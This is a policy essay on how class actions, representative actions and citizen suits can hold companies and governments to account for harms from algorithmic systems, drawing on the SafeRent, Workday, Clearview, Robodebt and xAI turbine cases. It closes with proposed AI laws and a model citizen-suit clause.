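Mary Louis, a 54-year-old Black woman in Massachusetts, had a housing voucher, a public subsidy that paid about 69% of her rent. When she applied for a flat, the management company rejected her because of her SafeRent score. She offered references from her landlord and employer, but the company told her it did not accept appeals and could not override the screening. She had to take a flat that cost $200 a month more, in an area with more crime. This account comes from her complaint, as summarised by the judge in *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (Kelley, 2023).

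Louis sued SafeRent and the management company in May 2022. Her fellow plaintiffs were Monica Douglas, another Black woman with a voucher, and a non-profit that helps people find housing. A different landlord had rejected Douglas but changed its mind after a housing group helped her appeal.

SafeRent scored applicants from 200 to 800, using information such as their credit history, overdue debts and past evictions. The score ignored vouchers, even though a public agency pays much of a voucher holder's rent directly to the landlord. Each landlord chose a minimum score without knowing how SafeRent calculated it.

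The plaintiffs argued that relying on credit history hurt Black and Hispanic applicants more. In October 2021, the median credit score was 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers. The plaintiffs did not need to prove that SafeRent meant to discriminate, because US housing law also covers "disparate impact", where a practice harms one group disproportionately without a good enough reason.

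SafeRent (2022) replied that landlords were responsible for housing decisions, so the Fair Housing Act did not apply to a company that only screened tenants. The federal government told the court that the Act did cover screening companies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Louis et al. v. SafeRent et al*. Kelley rejected SafeRent's defence in July 2023, noting that the Act bans making housing unavailable because of race and does not mention who makes the final decision. She also found it plausible that SafeRent "effectively controls the decision", since nobody else controlled how it calculated the scores.

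Judges have to assume at this stage that the plaintiffs' account is true, so SafeRent could have raised the same defence again at trial. Instead, the two sides went to a mediator and signed a settlement in March 2024. It covered two classes of voucher holders who had been denied housing in Massachusetts because of their SafeRent score. One class included all such voucher holders denied since May 2021, and the other included Black or Hispanic voucher holders denied since May 2020.

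The lawyers then had to find these people. The *Order Certifying the Classes for Settlement Purposes* (2024) from the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts required SafeRent to hand over contact details for everyone in the state whom it had recommended rejecting or accepting only with conditions. People had 90 days after the notice was sent to claim money, opt out or object. Claimants had to prove or swear that they had held a voucher. No class member objected, according to the court's *Final Approval Order* (2024), which ended the case that November.

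The *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) capped SafeRent's total payment at $2.275 million. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC*, the judge awarded the plaintiffs' lawyers $1.1 million for fees and costs and gave Louis and Douglas $10,000 each. That left $1.155 million for the class, minus the cost of sending notices and processing claims.

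SafeRent also agreed to change its product for five years:

- It may not give landlords its score, or a recommendation based on it, for applicants with vouchers.
- Before using one of its ordinary scores, a landlord has to certify that the applicant does not have a voucher.
- SafeRent can offer a new score for voucher holders only if the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, or another organisation that both sides accept has found it valid for them.

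These limits also apply outside Massachusetts, and the court can enforce them for the full five years. They let an outside group keep a product off the market on behalf of the people it might harm, which is more power than most people consulted about AI systems have had.

The agreement has a large gap, though. SafeRent can still send landlords an ordinary credit score from another company, even for a voucher holder, and landlords can still set a cutoff for that score. The plaintiffs had complained mainly about the use of credit history. SafeRent admitted no fault. It told Fortune (2024) that its scores complied with the law but that litigation was "time-consuming and expensive".

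### When the landlord decides

SafeRent's defence has since worked in another case. In February 2026 the company, sued under its former name of CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, won an appeal in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit (*CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols*, 2026). Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail to live with her after he had a serious accident. The company's software found a shoplifting charge against him, which was later withdrawn, and the landlord turned him down.

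The court agreed that a screening company can be liable under the Fair Housing Act. But it ruled that this company had not caused the rejection, because the landlord had chosen which criminal records counted and made the decision. It also held that the housing centre that sued with Arroyo lacked standing, since it had only spent money opposing the software.

This case differed from Louis's because the criminal records tool searched for whatever the landlord specified, whereas SafeRent calculated its score with a formula that landlords could not see or change. The ruling does not bind courts in Massachusetts, but it gives vendors a reason to add more settings to their products so they can say that the customer decided. A landlord who accepts the default settings without understanding them has not made much of a decision, so a court should look at how landlords actually use the software.

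Local consumer law may offer another way to sue. EPIC's *Judge Says DC Consumer Protection Law May Hold Tenant Screening Company Liable* (2025) describes a suit by an association of consumer advocates against the screening company RentGrow over allegedly inaccurate and biased reports. EPIC represents the association. In November 2025, a judge in Washington, D.C., let the suit proceed, but the court has not yet decided whether the reports broke the law.

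### Job applicants against Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and was rejected every time. He sued Workday in 2023. Three other applicants have joined him as named plaintiffs, and between them they allege discrimination by race, sex, age and disability.

The age claim uses a different procedure, called a collective action. People must send in a form to join, whereas members of a class action are included unless they opt out. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally approved a group of applicants aged 40 and over who had used Workday's platform since September 2020 and "were denied employment recommendations", according to *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (Mealey's). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the standard for approval is low at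 this first stage and that courts examine the evidence more closely later.

Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that Lin thought the same evidence could show whether the software disadvantaged older applicants, however much weight each employer gave its recommendations. Workday warned that the group could include hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice", according to JCA's *Hiring Discrimination Lawsuit Claiming Ageism*.

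The deadline to join was 7 March 2026, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers, Wiggins Childs and Winston Cooks (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that more than 15,000 people joined. Even if only a million people were eligible, that would be 1.5% of them. Many of the others probably never heard about the case or didn't know that their applications had gone through Workday.

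The plaintiffs have won most of the early arguments. According to HR Dive, Lin rejected Workday's argument that federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants sue over disparate impact. In June 2026 she also let the plaintiffs use California law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) explains that this could help applicants who live in other states.

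Other rulings went less well for the applicants. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that attorney-client privilege lets Workday keep its bias-testing data private. In January the judge said evidence suggested that the applicants' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel". This matters because the other members of a class depend on lawyers they didn't choose.

On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age group and to refuse to certify the other claims as a class action. It said there was no evidence that its AI had scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. In statements to the court, applicants described the same rejections and lack of replies from 112 employers that had switched on the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. The hearing is on 9 March 2027, and Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*,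 also forecasts a decisive hearing that month.

Workday's argument is partly right, because a person the software never scored has no claim. But applicants can't see which features an employer switched on, so they could hardly have checked before joining the case. The judge could limit the group to people who applied to employers that used the features. Workday says each employer configured them differently, and she will have to decide how much that matters.

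### Clearview's shares and Australia's debts

Clearview AI copied billions of photographs from the internet and sold police a tool for identifying the people in them. Most of those people had never dealt with Clearview. Several of them brought class actions, many under Illinois's biometric privacy law, but Clearview could not afford a large payment. In March 2025, a judge approved an unusual settlement that instead gives the class a 23% stake in the company. The stake was worth about $52 million, based on the $225 million valuation used in the settlement.

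The class gets paid if, for example, Clearview is sold or lists its shares. Until September 2027, a court-appointed official can instead demand 17% of the company's revenue since the deal was approved. Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia objected to the deal, partly because it did not restrict what Clearview does. Under the deal, class members who object to Clearview searching their faces will get more money if it sells more searches.

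An earlier suit by the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups did more to change Clearview's conduct. In 2022 the company settled it by agreeing not to sell its database of faces to most private businesses in the United States. That suit was not a class action and got no money for the people in the photographs.

Governments can also face group suits over automated systems. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, used simple arithmetic instead of AI to decide whether people had received too much in benefits. It averaged a person's annual income over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and then lost her job would appear to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight while she was unemployed, so the government would demand some of her benefits back. The scheme wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

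One woman challenged her debt in court in 2019, and the government cancelled it before a judge could rule on the method. It conceded a second test case that November and admitted the debt was unlawful. A class action for everyone else settled a year later for A$112 million in compensation, on top of refunds and cancelled debts. After a public inquiry uncovered more evidence about what officials had known, the government agreed in September 2025 to pay another A$475 million.

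The government had announced most of the refunds before it settled the class action, so the lawsuit was not the only reason for them. But a test case for one person could not have won compensation for hundreds of thousands of others. The government could also find these people easily because it had sent them the bills.

### People who never accepted the terms

Many companies' terms of service require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator individually and bar them from joining a class action. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court held that federal law generally lets companies enforce such terms. A chatbot company's paying customers may therefore be unable to sue it together.

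People harmed by an AI system they never used can usually avoid arbitration, because they never agreed to the company's terms. In 2021 a federal appeals court refused to send children's claims against Amazon to arbitration. The children said that Alexa devices in their homes had recorded their voices. Their parents had accepted Amazon's terms, but the children had not.

A court may still enforce the terms against someone who bases her own claim on the contract, or whose agent accepted it for her. Many job and rental applicants also have to click "accept" on a website before they can apply, so they may have given up their right to a class action without noticing. A law could make such terms unenforceable against people who accept them only to apply for a home or a job.

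Users can sometimes avoid arbitration as well. Bot Mutiny reports that a judge refused to send a suit brought by Grok's paying subscribers to arbitration because xAI had not displayed its terms clearly enough on the sign-up page. Non-users still have an advantage, but it is limited and does not help them prove their claims. Clayton Zellmer, who had never used Facebook, sued its parent company for scanning his face in photographs his friends had uploaded. He lost on appeal in 2024 because the data from the scans could not identify him.

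### Who gets the money

Most people who could claim money from a settlement never do. *Consumers and Class Actions*, a 2019 Federal Trade Commission study, examined 149 consumer settlements. In the median settlement, 9% of eligible people claimed. The average was 4% when larger settlements counted for more. If 9% of the 3,000 rental applicants in the earlier example claimed, 270 would get a payment.

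The claim rate could be even lower for affected non-users. A rental applicant may remember the landlord who rejected her but have never heard of the screening company named in the notice, and may think the letter is a scam. By contrast, about 22% of eligible people filed claims in Facebook's $650 million settlement over face recognition in Illinois. They were Facebook users, so the company could notify them through its own service.

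A settlement can avoid much of this problem by paying people automatically when the company's records show who they are. That would have been difficult in the SafeRent case because the lawyers had to find out who held vouchers. Notices can also be clearer. An opening line such as "A landlord may have rejected you because of this score" would mean more to a former applicant than the name of the case.

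Critics of class actions say that the lawyers gain the most. *An Empirical Study of Class Action Settlements and Their Fee Awards* (2010), by the law professor Brian Fitzpatrick, covers 688 settlements that federal judges approved in 2006 and 2007. Lawyers received about 15% of the $33 billion paid out. In a typical settlement they received about a quarter, but a few enormous settlements with low percentages bring down the overall share.

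In the SafeRent case, fees and costs took 48% of the money, so the lawyers received about as much as all the class members together. This supports the critics, but the lawyers also won five years of limits on SafeRent's product, which have no monetary value in the settlement. Two of the three organisations representing the class were non-profits. Louis could not have paid for the case herself, and without the fees there might have been no money or limits.

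The larger danger is that lawyers accept a bad settlement because it pays them well. A judge has to approve the deal, but by then both sides want it approved, and few class members have enough money at stake to hire someone to argue against it. Judges may not be able to tell whether a promised change to an algorithm would make a difference, so they could ask for an independent review.

Fitzpatrick found that about 23% of the settlements included a court order or something similar, such as a promise to change a practice. The figure was about three-quarters in civil rights cases, which is encouraging for people suing over biased software. The study did not check whether companies kept their promises.

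Class actions may also deter misconduct by companies that nobody has sued. The best evidence comes from suits by shareholders. In *Do Securities Class Actions Deter Misreporting?* (2018), Justin Hopkins studied a 1999 ruling that made these suits harder to bring in the western United States. After the ruling, companies there misreported their accounts more often than companies elsewhere. This suggests that the threat of a class action had deterred some misreporting. But shareholders have audited accounts to examine and large losses to recover. Rejected applicants have neither, so the threat may deter vendors of screening software less.

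The closest example from AI is Facebook, which shut down its face recognition system in November 2021, months after a judge approved the $650 million settlement. Facebook also faced pressure from regulators and the public, so nobody can say how much the suit contributed. Most people covered by class actions would otherwise get nothing, so the charge that lawyers profit, though fair in some cases, isn't a good reason to abolish these suits.

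### Group suits in Europe

European countries have generally been more cautious about group suits, partly to avoid American-style litigation. In most of them, the losing side pays much of the winner's legal costs, which makes a large case riskier to bring. The EU's Representative Actions Directive of 2020 requires every member state to let approved organisations bring actions on behalf of affected consumers. An organisation can seek an injunction without individual consumers' consent. For compensation claims, each country decides whether consumers must opt in or are included unless they opt out, but people living in other countries must always opt in.

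The directive covers only breaches of the laws on its list. *Article 110* of the AI Act, published by the European Commission, adds the Act to that list. A consumer organisation can therefore sue a company that breaks the AI Act and harms consumers.

The directive defines a consumer as someone acting outside their trade or profession. A person renting a home from a commercial landlord probably qualifies. Someone applying for a job probably does not, and a benefit claimant is dealing with the state, not a business. It is unclear whether the definition covers a woman shown in a generated image who has never dealt with the company. The AI Act treats hiring and welfare systems as high-risk, but the people affected by these systems may be unable to use the Act's main route to a group suit.

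A legal scholar argued in 2026 that EU law has a further gap for groups that an algorithm creates. A model may sort people into groups such as "likely defaulters" or "teenagers at risk of depression", whose members do not know they belong to a group, let alone who else is in it. The AI Act recognises that systems can harm "groups of persons", but data protection law gives remedies to identifiable individuals, and the directive gives them to consumers. An organisation could get an injunction that protects the whole group, but it could hardly get compensation for people nobody can identify.

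The scholar uses two cases to support this argument. In the first, C-319/20, the German consumer federation sued Facebook's parent company. It could sue without users' instructions because it wanted to stop a practice, not seek compensation. Data protection law requires individuals to authorise compensation claims made on their behalf.

The second case is a Dutch foundation's claim against Oracle and Salesforce on behalf of about 10 million internet users. The foundation says the companies tracked people across websites and sold advertisers access to their profiles without valid consent. Under Dutch law, such a claim can include people in the Netherlands unless they opt out. In 2024, an appeal court allowed the case to go ahead, even though most of the foundation's supporters had shown their support only by clicking a button on its website. But the claim covers only people whose data the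 companies processed, and it leaves out people in other countries who were tracked in the same way.

The argument is right about some groups but probably overstates the problem for others. Once a company uses a prediction to reject an applicant, it normally has her name, and data protection law applies. In the SafeRent case, the company's own database supplied the contact list. Identifying the people affected is much harder when a system shows them fewer job adverts, because nobody keeps a list of the adverts they missed. The scholar also accepts that a better procedure for suing will not help if no law forbids what the system did.

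The proposed reforms include:

- including people unless they opt out, even across borders;
- accepting online clicks as proof that an organisation has public support;
- sorting victims into categories by how badly they were harmed, and setting compensation for each;
- giving approved bodies an express right to represent groups affected by high-risk AI;
- giving priority to those bodies' complaints under the AI Act;
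- letting trade unions and civil rights groups sue for people who are not consumers.

Letting organisations sue for people who are not consumers would help affected non-users most, because it would cover job applicants and benefit claimants. Setting compensation by category would also save a court from calculating thousands of separate losses. Counting clicks as support is riskier, because someone can click without understanding the case or trusting the organisation to settle it for her.

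Some organisations have already tried to use the AI Act this way. In February 2025 the Dutch foundation SOMI announced collective suits in Berlin against TikTok and X that relied partly on the Act. Both suits were on behalf of the platforms' users. There is no well-known case yet for people who never used the system that harmed them. Most of the duties such a case would rely on, including those for hiring and credit software, do not apply until December 2027.

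## Letting citizens enforce AI law

Colorado has budgeted for less than half of one extra employee to enforce its new law on automated decisions, and only the attorney general may enforce it. US environmental law copes with thinly staffed regulators by letting other people enforce the law too. In a citizen suit, a private person sues a company that is breaking a public law, or an agency that is failing to carry one out, to make it comply rather than to recover a loss. Rosser and Perkins (2022), in *Supplement or Supplant?*, note that nearly every major federal environmental statute since the 1970s has a clause allowing these suits.

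### The parts of a citizen suit

Congress wrote the first citizen-suit clause into section 304 of the Clean Air Act in 1970. Section 505 of the Clean Water Act, from 1972, is very similar.

Both let "any person" sue, although a plaintiff must still show an injury in fact to get into federal court. They can sue a company or public body that is breaking a pollution limit or operating without a permit. They can also sue the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for failing to do something the law requires, such as issuing a rule by a deadline, but not to challenge choices that Congress left to the agency.

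In most cases a citizen must notify the company, the EPA and the state 60 days before she sues. This gives the company time to fix the problem and the government time to take over the case. She cannot sue if the government is already "diligently prosecuting" the same violation in court, though she can usually join its case. This limit on suing keeps a company from having to fight two enforcers at once.

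Companies have tried to exploit this bar. In *Laidlaw*, a case about mercury in a South Carolina river, the company's lawyer asked the state to sue the company, drafted the state's complaint and paid the filing fee. The state settled for $100,000 on the last day of the notice period. The trial judge let environmental groups sue anyway, because the state had not pursued its case diligently, and later imposed a penalty of $405,800. But most appeals courts that have considered the question let a genuine government settlement end a citizen suit, even if the citizens sued first.

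Citizens can normally sue only over a continuing violation. A Virginia meat-packing company had repeatedly exceeded the limits in its water permit, and its last reported violation came a month before two environmental groups sued. *Citizen Suits and Civil Penalties Under the Clean Water Act* describes how appeals courts had disagreed about suits over past violations. In *Gwaltney v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation* (1987), the Supreme Court held that the Clean Water Act does not allow suits over violations that are wholly in the past. The groups had to allege in good faith that the company was still violating its permit, at least now and then. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the 60-day notice would be pointless, because a company that used the time to comply could still be sued.

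The drawback is that a company can break the law until it receives a notice, then stop and pay nothing. In 1990, Congress partly fixed this for the Clean Air Act by allowing suits over past violations if there is evidence that the company repeated them.

Penalties go to the US Treasury, and the person who sues cannot claim damages under these clauses. But if she wins, the judge can order the other side to pay for her lawyers and experts. Without that, few people would spend years on a case that could earn them nothing.

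### Who sues, and where

Citizen suits are fairly rare. Between 1998 and 2003, people sent about 550 notices of intent to sue a year under the main pollution laws, up from fewer than 100 a year around 1980. All civil environmental cases together have made up less than 1% of federal civil litigation every year since 1988, and their number has declined, according to *What We Learned From 25,775 Environmental Lawsuits* in Issues in Science and Technology.

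Organisations largely determine where the suits happen. Gardner (2025), in *Organized Interests in Private Enforcement*, found that notices under the Clean Water Act depended on the presence of interest groups. Adelman and Reilly-Diakun (2022), in *Environmental Citizen Suits and the Inequities of Races to the Top*, found that a disproportionate share of suits are in a few states that already have strong environmental programmes. They argue that this can push polluting development towards states where both suits and enforcement are weak. They separately counted suits about procedural failures, such as a missing study, which are often cheaper to prove than pollution. These made up almost 40% of the suits they studied.

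Suits against the government have also been a weak defence against officials who don't want to enforce the law. Adelman and Glicksman (2020), in *Reevaluating Environmental Citizen Suits in Theory and Practice*, looked at 15 years of cases under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) and another statute and found little evidence that the suits made up for officials' failure to enforce the law. The plaintiffs had too little money to bring many suits.

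Where a suit is brought could matter less for AI than for factories. A suit over a factory in Massachusetts does nothing for people in Alabama, but the SafeRent settlement in Massachusetts changed a product that landlords use across the country. Suits against a single landlord or welfare office would still depend on whether a capable organisation works nearby.

Private suits might also replace public enforcement. Langpap and Shimshack (2010), in *Private citizen suits and public enforcement*, tried to isolate this effect and found that citizen suits led regulators to monitor more but impose significantly fewer sanctions. A regulator may reasonably leave a polluter to the people already suing it, but total punishment then grows by less than the number of suits suggests. An AI law in a state like Colorado would probably lose little public enforcement this way, because a regulator that rarely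 imposes sanctions has few to cut.

### Published measurements

The Clean Water Act makes citizen suits unusually easy to prepare. A company needs a permit to discharge waste into a river, and the permit requires it to collect and report data on its discharges, as *The Diminished Need for Citizen Suits to Enforce the Clean Water Act* explains. The public can read these reports, so a neighbour could compare the reported amount of each pollutant with the permitted amount without taking a sample or hiring a chemist. In *Gwaltney*, the company's own reports listed its violations.

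Citizen enforcement works when the law makes companies publish a number and sets a limit to compare it with. New York City's hiring law requires the number but sets no limit. A law that only told companies to use "reasonable care" would do neither, and each suit would become a dispute between experts.

An AI law could ask for figures like these:

| System | What the company or agency would publish | What it would have to meet |
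|---|---|---|
| Tenant screening | Days taken to correct each disputed record | A fixed number of days |
| Hiring software | Share of each group that it recommends | A minimum ratio, or a documented justification |
| Fraud detection | Share of flags that turned out to be wrong | The share the council approved |
| Image generator | Hours taken to act on reports of sexual images | 48 hours |
| Chatbot | Days taken to act on threats its reviewers found credible | A deadline for action |

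The first and fourth would be easiest to enforce because a company can count days and hours without deciding what fairness means. The figures for hiring software could mislead, since a low ratio for a single job might be due to chance. A chatbot company could make its figures look good by judging fewer threats credible, so someone outside the company would have to check a sample of the reviews.

Companies may also prefer not to measure something if the result could lead to a lawsuit. Water law deals with this by treating a missing report as a violation and a falsified report as a crime. An AI law would need both rules, because outsiders can't see a false eviction record in a company's database the way they can see a discoloured river.

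### Paying the enforcer

California has two schemes that give part of the penalty to whoever enforces the law.

Proposition 65, which California voters passed in 1986, requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to chemicals known to cause cancer or reproductive harm. Anyone can enforce it after giving 60 days' notice. Penalties run up to $2,500 per violation per day, and the enforcer keeps a quarter. In 2017, private enforcers reached 688 settlements worth about $26 million, and about three-quarters of that money went to lawyers' fees and costs, according to the state attorney general. Enforcers sent more than 4,000 notices in 2023.

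The number of settlements doesn't show whether anyone became safer. Businesses often put up warnings to avoid being sued, and Californians see so many that they may stop reading them. But the law has also changed products, since companies tend to dislike telling customers that something contains a carcinogen. Researchers at the Silent Spring Institute interviewed people at 32 manufacturers and retailers, and most said the law had prompted them to reformulate.

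A similar law for AI could lead to more notices without getting companies to change their products. If enforcers could collect money for each missing AI notice, landlords would write "we may use AI" on every form. That phrase is less embarrassing to a company than a cancer warning, so landlords would have little reason to change their software.

The Private Attorneys General Act of 2004 (PAGA) lets California workers sue employers for breaches of labour law and collect penalties for the state. A worker can sue over what happened to her colleagues without asking a judge to certify a class. Until 2024, the state took 75% of the penalties and the workers shared 25%. A 2021 report for a coalition of employers put lawyers' fees at an average of $372,000 a case and the average payment to a worker at about $1,100. The coalition wanted to abolish the law, so it had a reason to choose unflattering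 figures, but they do show that much of the money went to lawyers.

In 2024, business and labour groups agreed on a reform so that employers would withdraw a ballot measure to repeal the Act:

- Workers now get 35% of the penalties.
- A worker can usually sue only over kinds of violation she has suffered herself.
- An employer that took all reasonable steps to comply before receiving a notice pays at most 15% of the normal penalty, and one that does so within 60 days afterwards pays at most 30%.
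- Judges can order an employer to change its practices.

The lower caps are a sensible idea for AI. A vendor that regularly tested its software and corrected errors would owe much less than one that waited for a notice, so companies would have a reason to do this work before anyone threatened to sue.

### The gas turbines near Memphis

The best current test of a citizen suit against an AI company concerns air pollution. xAI runs its chatbot Grok at the Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, on electricity from gas turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The neighbours breathe the turbines' exhaust, but nothing Grok generates has harmed them, so the case is only indirectly relevant to AI outputs.

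The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, says xAI built the plant without the air permits the Clean Air Act requires. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that represents the NAACP alongside the Southern Environmental Law Center, says in *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* that the plant is half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school. Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026) describes the nearby community as predominantly Black.

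The NAACP followed the procedure closely. On 13 February 2026 it sent a notice to xAI, the state and the EPA about 27 turbines that could produce 495 megawatts. It sued on 14 April, 60 days later. In May it asked the judge to stop the turbines while the case continued.

xAI had no permit for these turbines, so the NAACP could not simply compare published emissions with a permit's limits. Other people found evidence that the turbines were running. Simon (2026), in *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations*, reported on thermal images taken from a drone, which showed heat from turbines in use. No drone can show that screening software has scored someone, which is why an AI law would depend more heavily on companies' own records.

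xAI's main defence was that Mississippi's regulator had told it the turbines were exempt because they sat on trailers and would stay for less than a year. Each weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about as long as two articulated lorries, as Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* notes. The EPA had also written in January 2026 that a turbine on a trailer can still count as stationary, though it was writing about a different set of rules.

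In June, the U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* asked the court to let the federal government join the case and to dismiss it "with prejudice", which would have stopped the NAACP from suing again over the same claims. The government argued that the Constitution leaves enforcement to the executive branch and that the armed forces rely on Grok. xAI went further and argued that citizen suits under the Clean Air Act are unconstitutional, according to E&E News' *Trump DOJ wants to sideline citizens in pollution fights*.

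Judge Debra Brown rejected these arguments in two rulings. On 19 October she let the government join the case but held that it could not end the case alone. She found "no 'fairly possible' interpretation" of the Act that would give it that power (Earthjustice, *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court*, 2026). The government then filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that it could end the suit (Moltzen, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, 2026).

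On 30 October, Brown denied xAI's request to dismiss the case. According to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026), she held that the plant was not a mobile source and that the state regulator's view did not bind her. She also upheld citizen suits, reasoning that people who sue in their own name over harm to themselves "are not exercising the federal government's executive power".

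The judge has not decided whether xAI broke the law, as The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026) stressed after the first ruling. By late November, Earthjustice had listed no ruling on the request to stop the turbines. The NAACP wants pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $12.4 million for a violation lasting 100 days.

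The case is useful for anyone drafting an AI law because both regulators had declined to require a permit. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm that advises companies, points out that the government can usually choose whether to punish a breach, but that here officials had decided there was no breach. If such a decision could block a citizen suit, people would be unable to sue when they most needed to. The government's claim against the NAACP is still pending, so a higher court could take a different view.

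The neighbours can also challenge a permit before turbines are installed, whereas the citizen suit began only after the turbines were in place. In April, the Southern Environmental Law Center appealed against a state permit for 41 turbines at the site, as it announced in *Groups appeal air permit for xAI’s personal power plant in North Mississippi* (2026).

### AI laws and bills that let people sue

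A private right of action lets private people, not only officials, sue over a breach of a statute. It usually lets the claimant recover money for her own injury, which a citizen suit does not.

The broadest current proposal in Congress is the *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025*, which Representative Yvette Clarke introduced in the House. It would ban developers and deployers from offering or using algorithms that cause an unjustified disparate impact in areas such as housing, jobs, credit and public benefits. Independent auditors would have to evaluate risky algorithms before deployment and describe any consultation with the communities the algorithms would affect. Section 403 contains the private right of action. In the version that Senator Ed Markey introduced in 2024, a successful claimant could recover three times their loss or $15,000 per violation, whichever was greater,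 plus legal fees.

The bill would have helped Mary Louis, the tenant in the SafeRent case. It protects people from discrimination over their source of income, which could include a housing voucher. She paid $200 a month more for another flat, so three times her loss over a year would be $7,200. She could have claimed $15,000 instead. The bill would also make the company show that a practice with unequal effects was necessary. Even then, the company would lose if another practice would have served the same purpose with a smaller difference between groups.

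The bill may not cover a city that uses an algorithm to score its own benefit claimants. It defines a deployer as someone who uses an algorithm for a "commercial act", meaning one done for money or something else of value. The company that built the software would be covered, because the definition of a developer expressly includes companies that make algorithms for governments.

Several narrower laws and bills also let people sue:

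| Law or bill | Who could sue | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| DEFIANCE Act (federal) | People shown in sexual deepfakes, against those who make or share them | Passed the Senate in January 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act (federal) | People harmed by a defective AI system | Introduced in September 2025 |
| New York AI Act | People harmed by biased decision software | Introduced in January 2025 |
| California SB 243 | Anyone injured by a breach of its rules on companion chatbots | In force since January 2026 |
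| Illinois Human Rights Act, as amended | Workers and job applicants, after a complaint to a state agency | AI provisions in force since January 2026 |

California's chatbot law does not say that the injured person must be a user. But its rules mostly concern suicide, children and telling users that they are talking to a machine, so the victim of a violent user would struggle to show that a breach caused her injury. Illinois took a simpler approach by adding AI to a civil rights law that people could already sue under.

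Colorado left a private right of action out of both its 2024 Act and the 2026 law that replaced it. Companies had spent two years fighting the first Act. An attorney general who must usually offer them 60 days to fix a violation is a more predictable enforcer than thousands of private lawyers. A single enforcer can also interpret a new law consistently, and a small landlord who misunderstands it is less likely to face a ruinous suit. These advantages depend on the attorney general having enough staff to bring cases.

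### Suits without proof of harm

The Progressive Policy Institute, a centrist think tank, makes the most detailed case against private enforcement in *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*. In it, Goldberg and Hansen object to laws that let people sue over a breach that hurt nobody. Goldberg is a partner at a law firm that defends companies.

Goldberg and Hansen argue that a public prosecutor can choose cases by how much they matter, while private lawyers look for the violations that pay best. An error may come from the developer, the deployer or the user. An attorney general can find out which and let an innocent company repair its model, but a lawyer paid from penalties has no reason to hold back. They add that people with real injuries can already sue under consumer, privacy and discrimination law.

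Opponents' best evidence against citizen lawsuits comes from a law on unwanted calls and texts, under which a company can owe up to $1,500 for each message. People filed 2,788 cases under it in 2024, 67% more than the year before. In another example, a woman filed more than 600 suits in five years against hotels whose websites lacked information for disabled guests, though she did not intend to stay at them. Defending such a case can cost more than settling it, so a small business may pay even if it did nothing wrong.

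Illinois's biometric privacy law supports their point about penalties. In 2023 the state's highest court ruled that a company could owe damages for each scan of a worker's finger. The restaurant chain White Castle, which had scanned its employees for years, estimated that it might owe more than $17 billion. The following year, the legislature limited damages to one payment per person.

Parts of the argument are weaker. Goldberg and Hansen write as if lawyers would keep the penalties, but penalties under the Clean Air Act go to the Treasury. They also misreport *Spokeo*, in which the Supreme Court sent Thomas Robins's suit back to the appeals court instead of holding that it should be dismissed.

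Civil rights and consumer groups, including the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, reply that public enforcers are too few and that their priorities can change after an election. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission filed about 110 job discrimination suits in fiscal year 2024, while private claimants file thousands. In April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to disparate impact cases. The SafeRent suit relied on disparate impact, and private claimants could keep using that theory only because the law did not leave enforcement to the government alone.

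These groups also respond that people often can't prove they were harmed until someone has proved the breach. A rejected applicant who received no notice does not know she has anything to sue over. Civil rights groups have long found biased landlords by sending pairs of testers, one Black and one white, to ask about the same flat. The testers did not intend to rent, but without them real applicants might never have learned why they were turned away.

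Both sides have a point, and a law could address both. The worst abuses that Goldberg and Hansen describe come from multiplying large fixed sums by thousands of trivial breaches. The groups are mostly defending the power to start a case when officials won't. A citizen suit with capped penalties keeps that power and removes most of the profit from suing.

### A model clause

A state could add something like this to a law on automated decisions:

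1. A person whom a covered system has scored, or an organisation with such a member, may sue a company or agency that is breaching this Act or that breached the same duty in two or more of the past twelve months.
2. They may also sue the regulator for failing to do something this Act requires by a set date.
3. They must give the defendant and the attorney general 60 days' notice, naming the system, the duty and the dates. A defendant that corrects a faulty notice to the public within that time owes no penalty for it.
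4. They may not sue while the attorney general is diligently pursuing the same breach in court, but they may join that case.
5. The attorney general may join their suit, but only the court may dismiss it.
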